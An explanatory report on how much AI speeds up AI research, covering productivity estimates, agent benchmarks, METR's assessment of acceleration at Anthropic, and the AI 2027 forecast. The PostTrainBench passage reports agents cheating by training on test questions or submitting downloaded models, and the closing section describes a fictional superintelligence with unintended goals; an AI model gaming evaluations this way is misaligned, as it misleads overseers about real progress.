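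The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa kept at one half for simplicity. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the same formula gives an uplift of exactly 2.

AI may also use more lines of code than a person would to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Kwa calculated that correcting for a factor of 1.83 would lower his estimate to about 2. Some of the code may be of little use, and researchers may write it because working with agents is fun. Kwa considered all this and settled on about 2.5. Nate Rush, who helped lead the 2025 trial, thought the increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. By Kwa's formula, a 2.5-fold increase in code gives an uplift of only 1.6.

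Evidence from ordinary software companies supports Rush's caution. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that agents increased lines of code by 30%, but the number of planned tasks that firms completed did not change significantly. The time from submitting a code change to merging it rose by 49%, and reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of changes. By Kwa's formula, 30% more code should raise output by only 14%, which a study could miss. But the longer reviews show that extra code can make more work for other people, which the formula leaves out. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck there too.

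This evidence best fits an uplift of between about 1.5 and 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers in mid-2026. Longer code alone cannot explain the eightfold figure, but the uplift could still be below 2, depending on how valuable that code is.

### From one researcher to the pace of AI progress

When a company's staff work faster, its AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated both speedups in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). He defined the engineering speedup as how much faster people would have to work at everything to be equally happy without AI. For engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, he estimated a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by April, but he thought AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2.

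He explained the arithmetic in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, using slightly higher guesses that he made after Anthropic announced a stronger model:

1. An uplift of 1.75 in engineering becomes about 1.55 for all the technical staff's work, because AI helps less with the rest of it.
2. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt assumes that research speed is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With the same computing power, it rises by 1.55^0.55, or 1.27 times.
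3. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than better methods, and faster staff do not enlarge those runs. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 1.27 + 1/3, or about 1.18 times as fast.

The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the final figure between 1.09 and 1.24. With an exponent of 0.55, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 5.3.

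Greenblatt's figures for early 2026 may have been too low, and they soon went out of date. In its 2026 assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial of productivity gains from AI would have to take place inside an AI company, because open-source developers and ordinary software firms do different work from AI companies. METR has considered assigning whole developers, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, though they could still refuse to take part. Assigning whole teams would be better, because a team that produces too much code also has to review it.

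A trial could give each team the same research goal and computing power and a month to work, and let teams with AI run as many agents as they liked. Senior researchers who did not know which teams had used AI would then judge the results, so nobody would gain by writing more lines of code.

If the output of similar teams typically varied by about 50%, a trial with 20 teams in each group would measure the uplift to within a factor of about 1.4. That is enough to distinguish an uplift of 1.6 from one of 2.8, but not from one of 1.8. If the true uplift is 2.5, each team without AI would lose 60% of a month's output, so the company running the trial would lose 12 team-months of work. It would also have to pay people well to stay in the trial. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month.

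Even this trial would measure only how much AI tools speed up the staff's work. To find out how much that faster work speeds up AI progress, the company would also have to give some teams more computing power than others and compare what they discovered.

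## AI systems that build other learning systems

Uplift describes how much AI helps human researchers. The second forecast is about AI doing the research itself, and OpenAI has set dates for this. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that in October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, announced plans for a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. Sam Altman said at the time that OpenAI might totally fail to meet these goals.

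### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had met the first goal, an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Pachocki had described the model as the research intern he wanted.

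This definition does not specify a success rate or limit the amount of help allowed. A system could meet it by finishing one three-day task in ten while a researcher stepped in every hour. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also judged the result by its own metrics. OpenAI's published success rates cover tasks of up to eight hours, not a few days. Even in October, agents finished only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

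OpenAI's researchers value the system highly. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI also asked what researchers would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the system does much of an intern's work and needs as much supervision as an intern. The first forecast therefore came true on time, by a loose standard.

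Anthropic was more cautious in February, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests.

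The goal for March 2028 is much harder, since an independent researcher has to work out which tasks are worth doing. Pachocki expected to reach it by further scaling up deep learning, and especially "in-context compute", the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem. More of it lets a model try another approach when one fails. Programs have used a simpler form of this trial and error to design neural networks since 2016.

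### Architecture search, 2016 to 2020

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, which researchers used to choose largely by trial and error. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google automated this choice for networks that recognise images. Their program ran in a loop:

1. **Propose.** A small neural network called the controller writes out a design, layer by layer. For each layer it chooses the height, width and number of the filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image.
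2. **Train.** The program builds the network and trains it on a standard set of small photographs.
3. **Score.** It measures the network's accuracy on photographs that were not in the training set.
4. **Repeat.** It uses the score as a reward to adjust the controller, which then proposes new designs.

The program trained 12,800 networks, using up to 800 graphics processors at once. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images, about the same as the best human-designed networks of the time.

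Zoph and Le's controller had four options each for the height, width and number of filters, or 64 combinations per layer. With 15 layers, that makes 64¹⁵ possible networks, or about 10²⁷. All of them were stacks of image filters, so the program could never have found the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which another group of Google researchers invented in 2017. In 2019 Google applied architecture search to transformers, starting from the human design, and found a modest improvement.

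Later researchers greatly reduced the computing that the search needed. Some searched only for a small block that the network repeats many times. Others let all the candidate designs share trained connections, so they did not have to train each new one from scratch. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that choosing designs at random, with shared connections, did about as well as the leading search methods. Much of the credit for the good results therefore belonged to the people who had decided which designs the search could consider.

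In 2020, Google's AutoML-Zero project assembled whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, keeping and altering the ones that scored best. On small problems, it rediscovered simple neural networks and a decades-old method for training them.

Architecture search automatically proposed and tested model architectures. People still chose the problem, the data, the training method and how to score the results, and they decided whether a better score mattered.

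Language models can propose a much wider range of changes because they write code, which can alter any part of a training program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses the same loop. A language model edits a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best versions go into the next round. One of its discoveries made part of the calculation for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so a learning system had helped slightly to build its successor. AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model try to predict what would happen if such gains grew and built on each other.

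### Tests of agents on machine-learning work

An agent that does research also has to understand unfamiliar code, set up experiments and decide how to use limited time. Tests of these skills include MLE-bench and PaperBench from OpenAI, RE-Bench from METR, CORE-Bench from researchers at Princeton University, and PostTrainBench from Ben Rank and colleagues (2026).

| Test | What the agent has to do | Standard for comparison | Best agent at launch |
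|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (2024) | Enter 75 past contests from Kaggle, a data-science site | Scores of the original entrants | Medal standard in 17% of contests |
| CORE-Bench (2024) | Reproduce a paper's results using its authors' code | The published results | About 20% |
| RE-Bench (2024) | Improve a program or model in seven research tasks | 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts | Slightly below the experts at eight hours |
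| PaperBench (2025) | Reproduce 20 papers without the authors' code | Researchers with doctoral training, who scored 41% on three of the papers | 21% |
| PostTrainBench (2026) | Turn a raw language model into a useful one in ten hours | Companies' own finished versions, which scored 51% | 23% |

Scores on some of these tests rose quickly. By January 2026, a system called ML-Master 2.0 had reached the medal standard in 56% of the MLE-bench contests. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark where AI systems reproduce papers' results using the original code, they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. That task mostly involves getting someone else's software to run, so it is weaker evidence of research ability than PaperBench.

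RE-Bench gives the most informative comparison of agents with people, because METR gave both the same tasks and equipment. One task was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics processor. Another was to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a model too large to test. In the simplest case, the score is (s − s₀)/(r − s₀), where s is the result, s₀ is the result of the program as supplied, and r is the result of METR's own strong solution. Leaving the program unchanged scores 0, and matching METR's solution scores 1.

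The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

People needed much of the first two hours to understand the problem, while agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people. The agents did best by making many short attempts and keeping the best one. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 10% chance per half-hour attempt, an agent has a 34% chance of success within two hours and 81% within eight. But if p is zero because the problem needs an insight that builds on several hours of work, more short attempts do not help. On PaperBench, OpenAI's o1 model similarly led at first, and people overtook it after about a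 day.

The eight-hour result almost certainly no longer holds for tasks like those in RE-Bench. METR included these tasks when measuring the time horizon of AI agents, which has since grown to at least 16 hours. An agent that can work productively for that long no longer depends on lucky short attempts. Comparing current agents with the same experts' scores would give a more certain answer.

Agents still do worse on longer tasks, as OpenAI found in its own research work. People probably now take days to overtake agents, rather than a few hours, but they do so sooner in work that no program can score.

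PostTrainBench is the closest of these tests to building a learning system. The agent is given a small language model that has only been pre-trained. It has ten hours and one graphics processor to train the model to do well at, for example, mathematics or coding. The companies that made these models had far more time and computing power for their own versions, so comparing the agents' 23% with the companies' 51% understates the agents' skill. More worryingly, some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded. A company that let such agents both train its models and report the results would be misled about its own progress.

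*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing tests are not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI R&D. The tests are most useful for identifying what an agent probably cannot do. An agent that fails at a small, well-specified training task is unlikely to manage a large, vague one, but success at the small task does not show that it can manage the large one.

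### Attempts at whole research projects

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), Chris Lu and colleagues, several of them at the Japanese company Sakana AI, described a system called the AI Scientist. It proposes an idea and searches published papers to check whether the idea is new. It then writes the code and runs a branching series of experiments, giving more attempts to the promising branches. Finally, it draws the charts and writes the paper, which an automated reviewer scores.

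The team sent three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, with the organisers' agreement. Human reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. That paper reported that a method for helping networks cope with new combinations of familiar elements had not worked.

The result shows that one system can carry a project from idea to finished paper. But people had selected the three papers from a larger number, and two of them fell short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) caution in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference. Sakana AI thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

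Agents did much better on a research problem with a clear score. The problem, known as weak-to-strong training, concerns how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate the situation by training a strong model on answers from a weaker one, some of which are wrong. They then measure how much of the strong model's advantage survives:

share of the gap recovered = (S − W)/(C − W)

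Here W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's answers. If W is 60% and C is 80%, S is 79.4% when the strong model recovers 97% of the gap and 64.6% when it recovers 23%.

Claude agents and two human researchers recovered those shares in an Anthropic project, according to the news site gentic.news. The researchers worked for a week. The agents used 800 hours of computing time, which cost about $18,000, or about $22 an hour.

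This is the best evidence so far that agents can improve on people's solutions to an open research problem, but the conditions favoured the agents. Each attempt produced a number, so they could use the same loop as architecture search, with far more freedom in what to propose. Two people working for a week is a weak human standard for a research problem. People had also chosen the problem and decided what would count as progress.

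Debugging research has no such score to guide the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues, citing OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), report that GPT-6 failed some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it described a test of this kind with 20 real problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day.

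An automated researcher would constantly have to diagnose faulty training runs, which is hard because they often produce no error message. The model just learns less than it should, and the cause could be the data, the code, the hardware or the idea being tested. Checking each explanation may take another experiment, so making many quick attempts is expensive.

### The stages that people still control

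Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide the transfer of AI R&D to AI systems into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They conclude that AI companies are close to handing over the work itself and have made the least progress in handing over the decisions.

Anthropic rated the automation of its AI R&D on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. The share in which AI led had risen from under 1% in February to 26%. None of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

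OpenAI shows signs of the same change. Several of its teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

**Choosing ideas** has changed more slowly. OpenAI asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. Pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said a person had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas behind both models.

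These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerges from a conversation. The recollections still matter because many AI researchers had expected ideas to be the harder part to automate. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

Progress in **judging ideas and results** is faster when the choice is between two clear options. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better in tests. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts, who did no better than guessing. Anthropic compared the next steps that models and researchers chose during real research sessions. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the person's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April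 2026, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

Somebody still had to supply the options and decide that the question was worth asking. TechRadar reports that between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, so analysis won't necessarily be the last thing AI learns. But OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lacked research judgement and handed in finished-looking work with serious mistakes. A wrong analysis can look as convincing as a right one, so people may be slower to hand over judgement than the success rates suggest.

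Agents already handle part of the work of **large training runs**. OpenAI's agents succeeded at most of the tasks that involved monitoring a run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. People still decide whether to start a run. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more, so an error in the plan could waste months of computing power. The length of a run also limits how much agents can speed up research, because a run takes just as long whether a person or an agent planned it.

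Companies have a strong reason to remove people from the process. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would finish in about a fifth of the time. As agents get faster, they could do more work in the time they spend waiting for each human approval, so a company that keeps these approvals may fall behind one that does not.

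### What would show that AI had taken over the work

In their March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI R&D and how well people can still oversee it. They recommend using several together, because each can mislead alone. The table uses six of the measures to examine whether AI has taken over the research or only become a widely used tool.

| Measure | Sign that AI has taken over | Other possible explanation |
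|---|---|---|
| Results of human, AI and mixed teams on the same research | Adding people to an AI team no longer helps | The chosen tasks suit AI |
| How researchers spend their time | They spend less of it on ideas and analysis as well as on coding | They are skipping work they should do |
| Number of researchers | It falls while progress continues | The company is cutting costs |
| What AI may do without approval | Agents may start large runs or release models | The company is taking more risks |
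| How the company uses its computers | Agents' own work takes a growing share | Much of that work is of little use |
| Capital's share of R&D spending | It rises | Computers are a larger expense for other reasons |

A single measure, such as capital share, is not enough to track how much research work AI has taken over. A company that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on research staff has a capital share of 90%. If it doubles its spending on computing and keeps the same staff doing the same work, the share rises to about 95%, even though AI has taken over none of that work.

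The public figures mostly measure how much companies use AI. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's customer prices, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever before, but the company's computing power had grown too. These figures show a large change in how research is done, but a company could spend as much on agents that produced nothing of value.

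By the measures in the table, AI had taken over much of the work of carrying out research by late 2026, but people still directed it. OpenAI wrote in September that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company was also still hiring, which partly explains why the recorded time its researchers spent on safety rose by 77% between January and September.

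Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects lasting several months, which is close to OpenAI's date. Their estimate extends the recent trend in METR's time horizon, which is weak evidence about research judgement, so it is not independent support for a fully automated researcher.

OpenAI could declare its second goal, an automated researcher, met in March 2028 by using a definition as loose as the one for its intern. A stricter test would give an AI system and a team of people and AI systems the same computing power, six months and the same broad aim, such as making training cheaper. The AI system working alone would have to choose its own questions, recognize when its experiments had failed and decide when to risk a large run. Outside researchers would then try to reproduce both sets of results without knowing who had produced which. OpenAI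 would meet its goal if the mixed team's results were no better than the AI system's.

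## METR's 2026 assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic

By late 2026 agents were doing much of the work of AI research, but the amount of work they did does not show how much faster AI was improving. METR tried to measure this acceleration (the ratio of the new pace to the old one) at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI in research.

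### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to their summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the data included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, measures of how efficient the training methods had become, staff numbers, and spending on agents. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews with key employees, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the results.

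METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on the missing evidence. In uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening pages, METR warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

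Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, since competitors would learn a lot from a list of what had sped up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for fast progress could raise their price. METR had less to gain. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

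### How an index can show a change of pace

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. It assumes that each model has one level of ability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The model's expected score on a test is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A program fits C, D and a to all the known scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, provided that scores from enough other models link those tests.

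On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A single score summarizes a model's ability fairly well because a model that is good at one test is usually good at the others. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, weaker pattern that separates Claude models from most others and probably reflects Anthropic's priorities. A change in those priorities could alter the company's scores even if the pace of its research stayed the same.

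An analyst estimates acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores of models from before a chosen date and another to the scores of later models, then dividing the second slope by the first. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report that came with the model, put the company's trend up to early 2026 at about 13.6 points a year. If the later slope were 26 points a year, the acceleration would be 26/13.6, or about 1.9.

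Two lines always fit past scores at least as well as one, so a better fit does not prove that the pace changed. To address this in a study of the whole field, Epoch AI hid some of the data and checked which curve predicted it best. A pair of separate lines did best on three of the four measures. The choice of date also matters, because an analyst who looks for the point where the scores seem to bend may mistake a few good models for a lasting change.

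METR placed the change in October 2025 and estimated that AECI had since grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and covers risks from AI, reports that METR repeated the calculation using other statistical methods, using other sets of tests, and leaving out some models, and that almost every version gave a result of around two.

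The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these, unreleased and code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one big jump in the spring, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace, as someone could argue from the public models alone.

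The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty about the two slopes. Drawing also on the evidence that Anthropic removed, METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, but it attached no probability to that range. Most METR staff on the project shared the overall judgement, but some disagreed. The team had thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power.

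How much a lasting doubling of the pace of progress should shorten a forecast depends on the trend the forecast already assumes. If a forecaster extended the slow trend of 2019 to 2025 and expected a milestone in six years, the doubling would cut the wait to three. But a forecaster who assumes that time horizons double every four months has already used the models of 2025 and 2026, so halving that forecast's waiting time would count part of the acceleration twice.

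### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR saw Anthropic's figures for training and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the faster progress. This is one of its firmest conclusions, though outsiders cannot check those figures. Although more computing power would be the simplest explanation, and Anthropic did use more, its computing power was already growing before October 2025. Steady growth would have kept the index on its old line, so computing power could explain the steeper line only if it had started growing faster.

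METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would then have made it about 1.8 times as fast, and everything else about 1.2 times. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is missing from the public version. The remaining evidence has three parts:

- Researchers at Anthropic said in interviews that AI had greatly sped up their own areas. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".
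- The change began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.
- Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

The argument from timing is weaker than it looks. AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's measured research work as late as February 2026, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. AI could explain most of the acceleration a year later only if its contribution grew as those causes faded. That is possible, and it would fit the rise in the estimate with each new set of models, but the explanation depends on both changes having happened.

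A precedent weakens the argument from persistence. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, across all companies, began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and continued at that pace into late 2025. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. AI agents could hardly do any research in April 2024, so an ordinary improvement in methods can nearly double the pace of progress for a year and a half.

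### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's best unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Programmers have also believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The median technical worker in METR's own spring survey expected AI to make their work only 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

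A formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, 2/3 × (uplift)^0.55 + 1/3, gives a rough estimate of how fast the company would progress at these uplifts relative to its old pace.

| Uplift | Where the figure comes from | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate for mid-2026 | 1.4 |
| 4.2 | Needed for AI to supply 80% of a doubling | 1.8 |
| 6 | Staff polls on Mythos 5 | 2.1 |
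| 12 | Staff polls in October | 2.9 |

METR's conclusion doesn't depend on the polls being accurate. Even if staff were overestimating their uplift almost threefold, AI could still supply 80% of a doubling. However, that share would require an uplift of 4.2, well above the 1.5 to 2.5 that best fitted the evidence for mid-2026. With an uplift of 2.5, AI would supply a little under half of the doubling.

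Uplift may have risen quickly after mid-2026. By the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers were producing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The formula that Kwa (2026) applied to the second quarter's eightfold rise would give an uplift of 6.7. But if the eightfold rise already included a lot of code that nobody needed, the 45-fold rise probably includes more. Greenblatt's formula may also be too pessimistic. Redwood Research quotes an even more pessimistic estimate that Anthropic made in the spring, that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift the company then saw.

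The published evidence is enough to conclude that AI causes a substantial part of the acceleration, and perhaps most of it, but not to support a figure as exact as 80%. METR may have had better reasons for that figure in the pages Anthropic removed.

### Objections to the doubling itself

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the scores rose but attributes part of the rise to Mythos Preview's training run, which was much larger than those of earlier models. Such a run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before, 80,000 Hours reports.

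Anthropic's figures from the spring show how this could happen. They put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, but Opus 4.7, released later, only about one point above it. The index would rise 13.6 points in a year at the old pace and 25.8 at 1.9 times that pace. If 5.8 of those 25.8 points were a single jump, the remaining 20 would be about 1.5 times the old pace. This calculation is rough because Anthropic may have revised the index since, but the result is nearly the same as Ord's.

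Ord's reading is compatible with METR's finding about computing power. METR ruled out faster overall growth in training compute, while Ord's reading is that Anthropic used an unusually large share of its compute for one run. If Anthropic makes such a jump only every few years, a forecast should not assume one every year.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left in. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Its judgment should carry some weight, because the team started out sceptical and had no financial stake in the answer. But the published argument is for a factor of between 1.4 and 1.9, and outsiders cannot check the unpublished argument for about two.

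Anthropic's old pace may also have been unusually slow. Claude 3 Opus scored about the same on Epoch's index as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier, so Anthropic was behind. A company that is behind can catch up quickly by adopting methods others have already found. If Anthropic's normal pace would have been a quarter higher than its recorded one, an acceleration factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of its own past ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

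All these estimates concern tasks that a program or another AI can grade. METR does not know whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. In an accounts office, for example, the doubling is therefore better evidence of faster progress on matching invoices than on settling disputes with suppliers.

The index could also be too low. METR points out that growth in mathematics scores has hardly sped up, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Some of the growth rates METR examined had risen further in recent months.

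### Whether the pace could rise again

METR saw a significant risk that better models would further speed up the research, because it found no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the following 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received new information, and Anthropic removed the analysis.

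80,000 Hours describes a possible sequence in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months. Greenblatt's formula suggests that each step would be hard, since the first doubling of the pace would take an uplift of 5.3 and the second would take about 22. Agents that could run many projects without waiting for people might reach an uplift of 22, but tools that mainly help people work faster probably could not.

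Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary, METR's view was that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's figures on automation are consistent with this, since people still supervised the work that AI led.

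Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended those figures and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could come close to full automation by the end of that year. Other ways of extending the figures give quite different dates. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches half of the work in February 2027 and all of it in February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches half by about October 2026 and 90% by early 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work, such as deciding whether to start a large training run, is harder.

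### Anthropic's own threshold

Before METR began its assessment, Anthropic had planned to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development by the time AI doubled the pace of its research progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it had not reached this threshold and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

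The statement was accurate, but the data could not support the distinction. METR's later estimate has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide for a difference of 0.03 to be meaningful. Whether the limit has been reached also depends on what it covers. An acceleration of two reaches it if it covers total progress, but METR's central figures give 1.8 for the part that AI causes, which falls short if only that part counts. A company that wants its safeguards ready in time would need to start work on them at a clearly lower acceleration, such as 1.5.

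Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not describe herself as part of the team, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic soon agreed in its latest filing for the share sale, based on the current pace and what it expects of its next models. McCandlish had promised a separate report on the speed of progress, with new security measures, "in the coming weeks". The filing included no such measures and said only that Anthropic was evaluating the implications.

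## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI would probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. They published the forecast five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They work with the AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts when AI research and all white-collar work will be automated. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast among them, gave only a 50% chance that AI research would be automated before 2029.

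The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming around the start of 2027. Its AI systems then take over the research and by the end of the year have built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The superintelligence has different goals from the ones its makers intended.

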